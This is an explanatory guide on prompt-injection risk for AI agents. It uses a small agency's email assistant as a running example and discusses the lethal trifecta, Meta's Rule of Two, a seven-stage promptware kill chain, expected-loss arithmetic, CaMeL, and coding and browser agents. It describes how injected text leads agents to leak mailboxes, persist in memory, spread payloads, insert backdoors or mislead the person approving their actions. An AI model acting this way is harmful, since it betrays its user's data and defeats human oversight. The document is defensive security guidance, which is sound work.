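For every harmful action on the page, Ana writes down what would stop it and whether the model can influence that check. The model can't influence her mail server's rules, but it can influence her own approval if the approval prompt repeats a deceived model's account of what it is doing.

### Three aids and their gaps

#### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An owner can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three, without knowing how often the model follows instructions in untrusted content. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

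A single tool can combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, could read public issues written by strangers, open private code and create pull requests that exposed that code. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that when users combine tools themselves.

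The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. A payload that makes Ana's assistant delete her mail doesn't need a way to send anything out, and Bankrbot lost three billion tokens without revealing a secret.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such damage by broadening the third property. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

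- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes things or communicates with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's main example is an email assistant much like Ana's, and she would lose something different depending on which property she removed.

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | Cost to Ana |
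|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders | It can't handle enquiries from strangers, which bring in new business |
| B | Work without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It can't look anything up in her real mailbox |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | New enquirers wait until she has time |

Removing property C suits Ana best, but none of the three options is fully reliable. An attacker can forge the sender's address to make a stranger's email look trusted, and Ana may approve a draft without reading it. Property C also includes less obvious ways to send data out, such as the images that carried data out of Copilot.

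An agent can change configuration during a session if it cannot change back. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) as safe. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. Grok's X account seemed to fit this description, since it read strangers' posts and published replies. But Bankrbot controlled the wallet, so an owner who applied the rule only to Grok would have missed that risk. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, and the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or false information in its answers.

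#### The promptware kill chain

Both of those aids concern what an agent can do, while *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack develops after the payload arrives. It borrows the term "kill chain" from conventional computer security, where it means a sequence of attack stages that defenders can interrupt.

| Stage | What happens | How it might look in Ana's case |
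|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The payload enters the model's context | The assistant reads a fake enquiry |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets past the model's refusals | The text claims to come from a security team |
| Reconnaissance | The payload makes the model find out what it can reach | The assistant lists its tools and folders |
| Persistence | The payload survives the session | The assistant saves it in memory |
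| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders | It checks the attacker's web page every morning |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads | Replies carry the payload to landlords' assistants |
| Action on objective | The attacker does the intended harm | Bank details leave the mailbox |

Attackers can skip stages. The assistant already forwards emails, so the thief may not need a jailbreak. None of the 36 studies and incidents that Brodt and colleagues examined involved more than five stages, and many were researchers' demonstrations. Only two involved giving an agent new instructions through prompts alone. In one, researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch commands from GitHub issues.

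The later stages are the most useful to an owner. If Ana deletes the hostile email but leaves a copy of the payload in the assistant's memory, the attack can resume. If the assistant has already sent the payload to her landlords, cleaning up her own account isn't enough.

Brodt and colleagues exclude traditional software exploits from their kill chain because these don't work by manipulating the model. An owner who relied on the kill chain alone could forget to patch a server like Langflow. The chain also leaves out what the attacker spends and earns. The number of stages is a poor measure of harm. For example, Grok lost its tokens in a short exchange of public posts.

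### A worked estimate for Ana's assistant

A rough calculation can help Ana compare possible changes. It multiplies the number of hostile messages a year by three probabilities and then by the loss from one successful attack:

Expected yearly loss = messages × chance the model obeys × chance a harmful action is reachable × chance the checks fail × loss

Each probability applies only to attacks that got through the step before it. The numbers below are illustrative. The third column assumes an improved model that obeys half as often, and the fourth assumes that Ana's mail server blocks anything the assistant sends to a new address.

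| | Now | Obedience halved | No mail to new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model obeys | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harmful action reachable | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Checks fail | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Loss from each | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **£4,000** | **£2,000** | **£400** |

The 5% in the last column allows for other ways out, such as a fraudulent link in the morning summary.

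The £4,000 is too uncertain to use as a budget. If three of the inputs could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about £150 to £108,000. The comparison between the columns is more reliable, because doubling the number of hostile messages or the size of the loss doubles every total. The mail rule still reduces the risk five times as much as the better model does. That result depends mainly on how much harm the rule prevents, which Ana can investigate by listing the ways out of the system.

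An average also hides how losses are spread over time. In most years Ana would lose nothing, and in roughly one year in five she would lose £20,000. If a theft could instead cost her £300,000 and close the agency, knowing that this was unlikely in any given year wouldn't help her much.

### Attackers who change the odds

The calculation treats each probability as a fixed property of the system. That works fairly well for crude payloads that attackers never revise, but it fails when a fraudster practises on a copy of the assistant until an email works.

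With the figures in the "Now" column, one ordinary hostile message costs Ana £40 on average. If the fraudster's tested email has a 50% chance of controlling the model, roughly what replays of successful attacks on the strongest models suggest, its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × £20,000 = £2,000, or 50 times as much. Halving the rate at which the model follows hostile messages in general may not reduce this at all, because the fraudster has to practise for longer but still sends only the version that worked.

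The probabilities aren't independent either. A payload that deceives the model can also shape the explanation the model gives Ana with its approval request, so the 40% chance that the checks fail may be too low in these cases.

With the mail rule in place, the tested email's expected cost drops to £200. The 5% could also change, because a determined fraudster would next try the remaining ways out. But Ana can list them and close them one by one, whereas she could never list every wording that might fool the model.

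The worst action an agent can take therefore needs its own limit, however low its estimated probability. Ana should ask what a thief could do with the assistant's login for a day and whether the agency would survive it. If it wouldn't, she could keep bank details out of the mailbox or restrict the assistant to the last 30 days of mail. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give early warning. The agency won't see those failures if the attacker practises on a separate account.

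### CaMeL and the price of strict limits

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to build such limits into an agent's design. Willison welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, the model only proposes actions, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to carry them out. Because CaMeL tracks where data came from, a policy could let the assistant write to an address that Ana typed but not to one it found in a stranger's email, however persuasive the email was.

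In the tests of forged data, CaMeL's strictest version more than halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which would leave Ana doing most of the assistant's work herself. She also couldn't easily buy such an assistant, since SC Media reports that no mainstream agent harness has adopted the design.

Other strict designs have similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that defences which control an agent's actions could triple its running costs or refuse so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

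An approach that takes less work is to make the agent plan all its actions from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Injected instructions then can't add a new tool to the plan, but they may still change details such as the account number in a payment (Brodt et al.). Attackers have also got around such plans by planting a conditional instruction, such as one to act the next time the user says "thanks".

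Ana can guard against the theft she fears most with a rule about recipients, which doesn't restrict the assistant's reading, searching or summarising. She doesn't need to make the whole assistant resistant to deception.

### Coding and browser agents

The same page of questions gives different priorities for other agents.

| Agent | Attack to plan for first | Best evidence | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
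| Email assistant | An outsider's email makes it send out private data | Staged attack (EchoLeak) | No mail to new addresses |
| Coding agent on a public repository | A stranger's issue makes it run a command that leads to publishing credentials | Confirmed exploitation (Cline), with the agent's obedience inferred | No credentials or shared cache within its reach |
| Browser agent with saved payment details | A web page persuades it to pay | Planted payload (the fake Python documentation) and simulated tests | A spending cap that the bank enforces |

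#### A coding agent on a public repository

Anyone with an account can write to this agent, and because it can run commands, an attacker could use it to steal passwords or distribute malware. In Meta's example, a coding agent with access to internal systems filters every source by author to keep out untrusted text. A public project can't do this if the agent's job is to read strangers' bug reports. The agent should therefore run on a temporary machine that holds no secrets and shares no files with jobs that do.

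Tampered packages come next, because the Nx malware is also a confirmed case of exploitation. A model that resists every injection can still install a bad package, so tampered packages need separate precautions, such as waiting before installing new versions.

The evidence for attacks on the code itself is weaker. In a demonstration that Brodt and colleagues include, a GitHub issue made Copilot insert a backdoor (a hidden way into the finished program) that could pass human review. The project could require a maintainer to check the actual changes instead of the agent's summary, which is sensible for strangers' contributions anyway.

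#### A browser agent with saved payment details

Every page, advert and product review is a possible entry point for this agent, and a scammer can profit without stealing any data. The fake Python documentation shows that somebody has tried this, though the only agents known to have paid were in a simulation. This evidence is much weaker than the Cline case, but it is enough to justify a spending cap because one is so easy to add.

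The next threat to plan for is the staged attack that used a forged "Buy Now" button. In Meta's example, a travel assistant asks a person to confirm every booking and payment. That would help only if the confirmation showed the seller and the amount, taken from the payment system instead of the model.

A spending cap on the card doesn't protect the other accounts open in the browser. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration in which a GitHub issue led Perplexity's Comet browser to leak a user's Gmail. Meta's travel assistant also avoids visiting web addresses it has constructed itself, which blocks a common way of sending data out. For general research, Meta recommends an isolated browser with no saved logins, so the owner could shop in one browser and do research in another.

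### Known attacks or assumed failure

OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommend that owners assume somebody will eventually fool the model, rather than plan for attacks that have already happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP also wants developers to limit what the model's outputs can reach.

David C, writing for the NCSC, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability, but he argues that they can't fully fix this one, so a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. Defaults improved only after about a decade of breaches.

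The NCSC has kept to this position. It helped write the Australian guidance, which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC urged isolation, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents in August 2026.

The case for planning around known attacks is that time and money are limited. SC Media calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are research demonstrations, although it too recommends assuming that the model will fail. A company that spends its security budget on elaborate defences against injection may neglect the software flaws and stolen passwords that criminals already use. SC Media also describes trial projects that failed because restrictions made the agents ineffective.

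An owner who plans only for known attacks can suffer a large, sudden and permanent loss if a new kind occurs. A project that waited for proof that criminals would hijack an issue-sorting agent could have provided that proof by being attacked itself, as Cline very probably did. Thefts through agents are also hard to detect, so an owner who waits for evidence of them may act too late.

An owner who wrongly assumes failure bears a smaller cost, but bears it every day. Suppose the mail rule makes Ana spend ten minutes on each of 230 working days a year sending replies to new enquirers. At £20 an hour, that costs about £770 a year. In the illustrative estimate, the rule saves £36 for each hostile message, so on average it pays for itself only if she receives at least 22 a year, and nobody can tell her whether she does.

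The worst case is a better guide here than the average. Ana can afford £770 but might not survive the theft of every landlord's bank details, so she should adopt the rule without waiting for a confirmed theft from a mailbox like hers. The same reasoning doesn't justify a design like CaMeL's strictest version for an assistant that only summarises public web pages, because a successful attack would do little more than spoil a summary. Evidence of real attacks is most useful for deciding what to fix first, and Ana should install overdue security updates before worrying about a forged calendar invitation.
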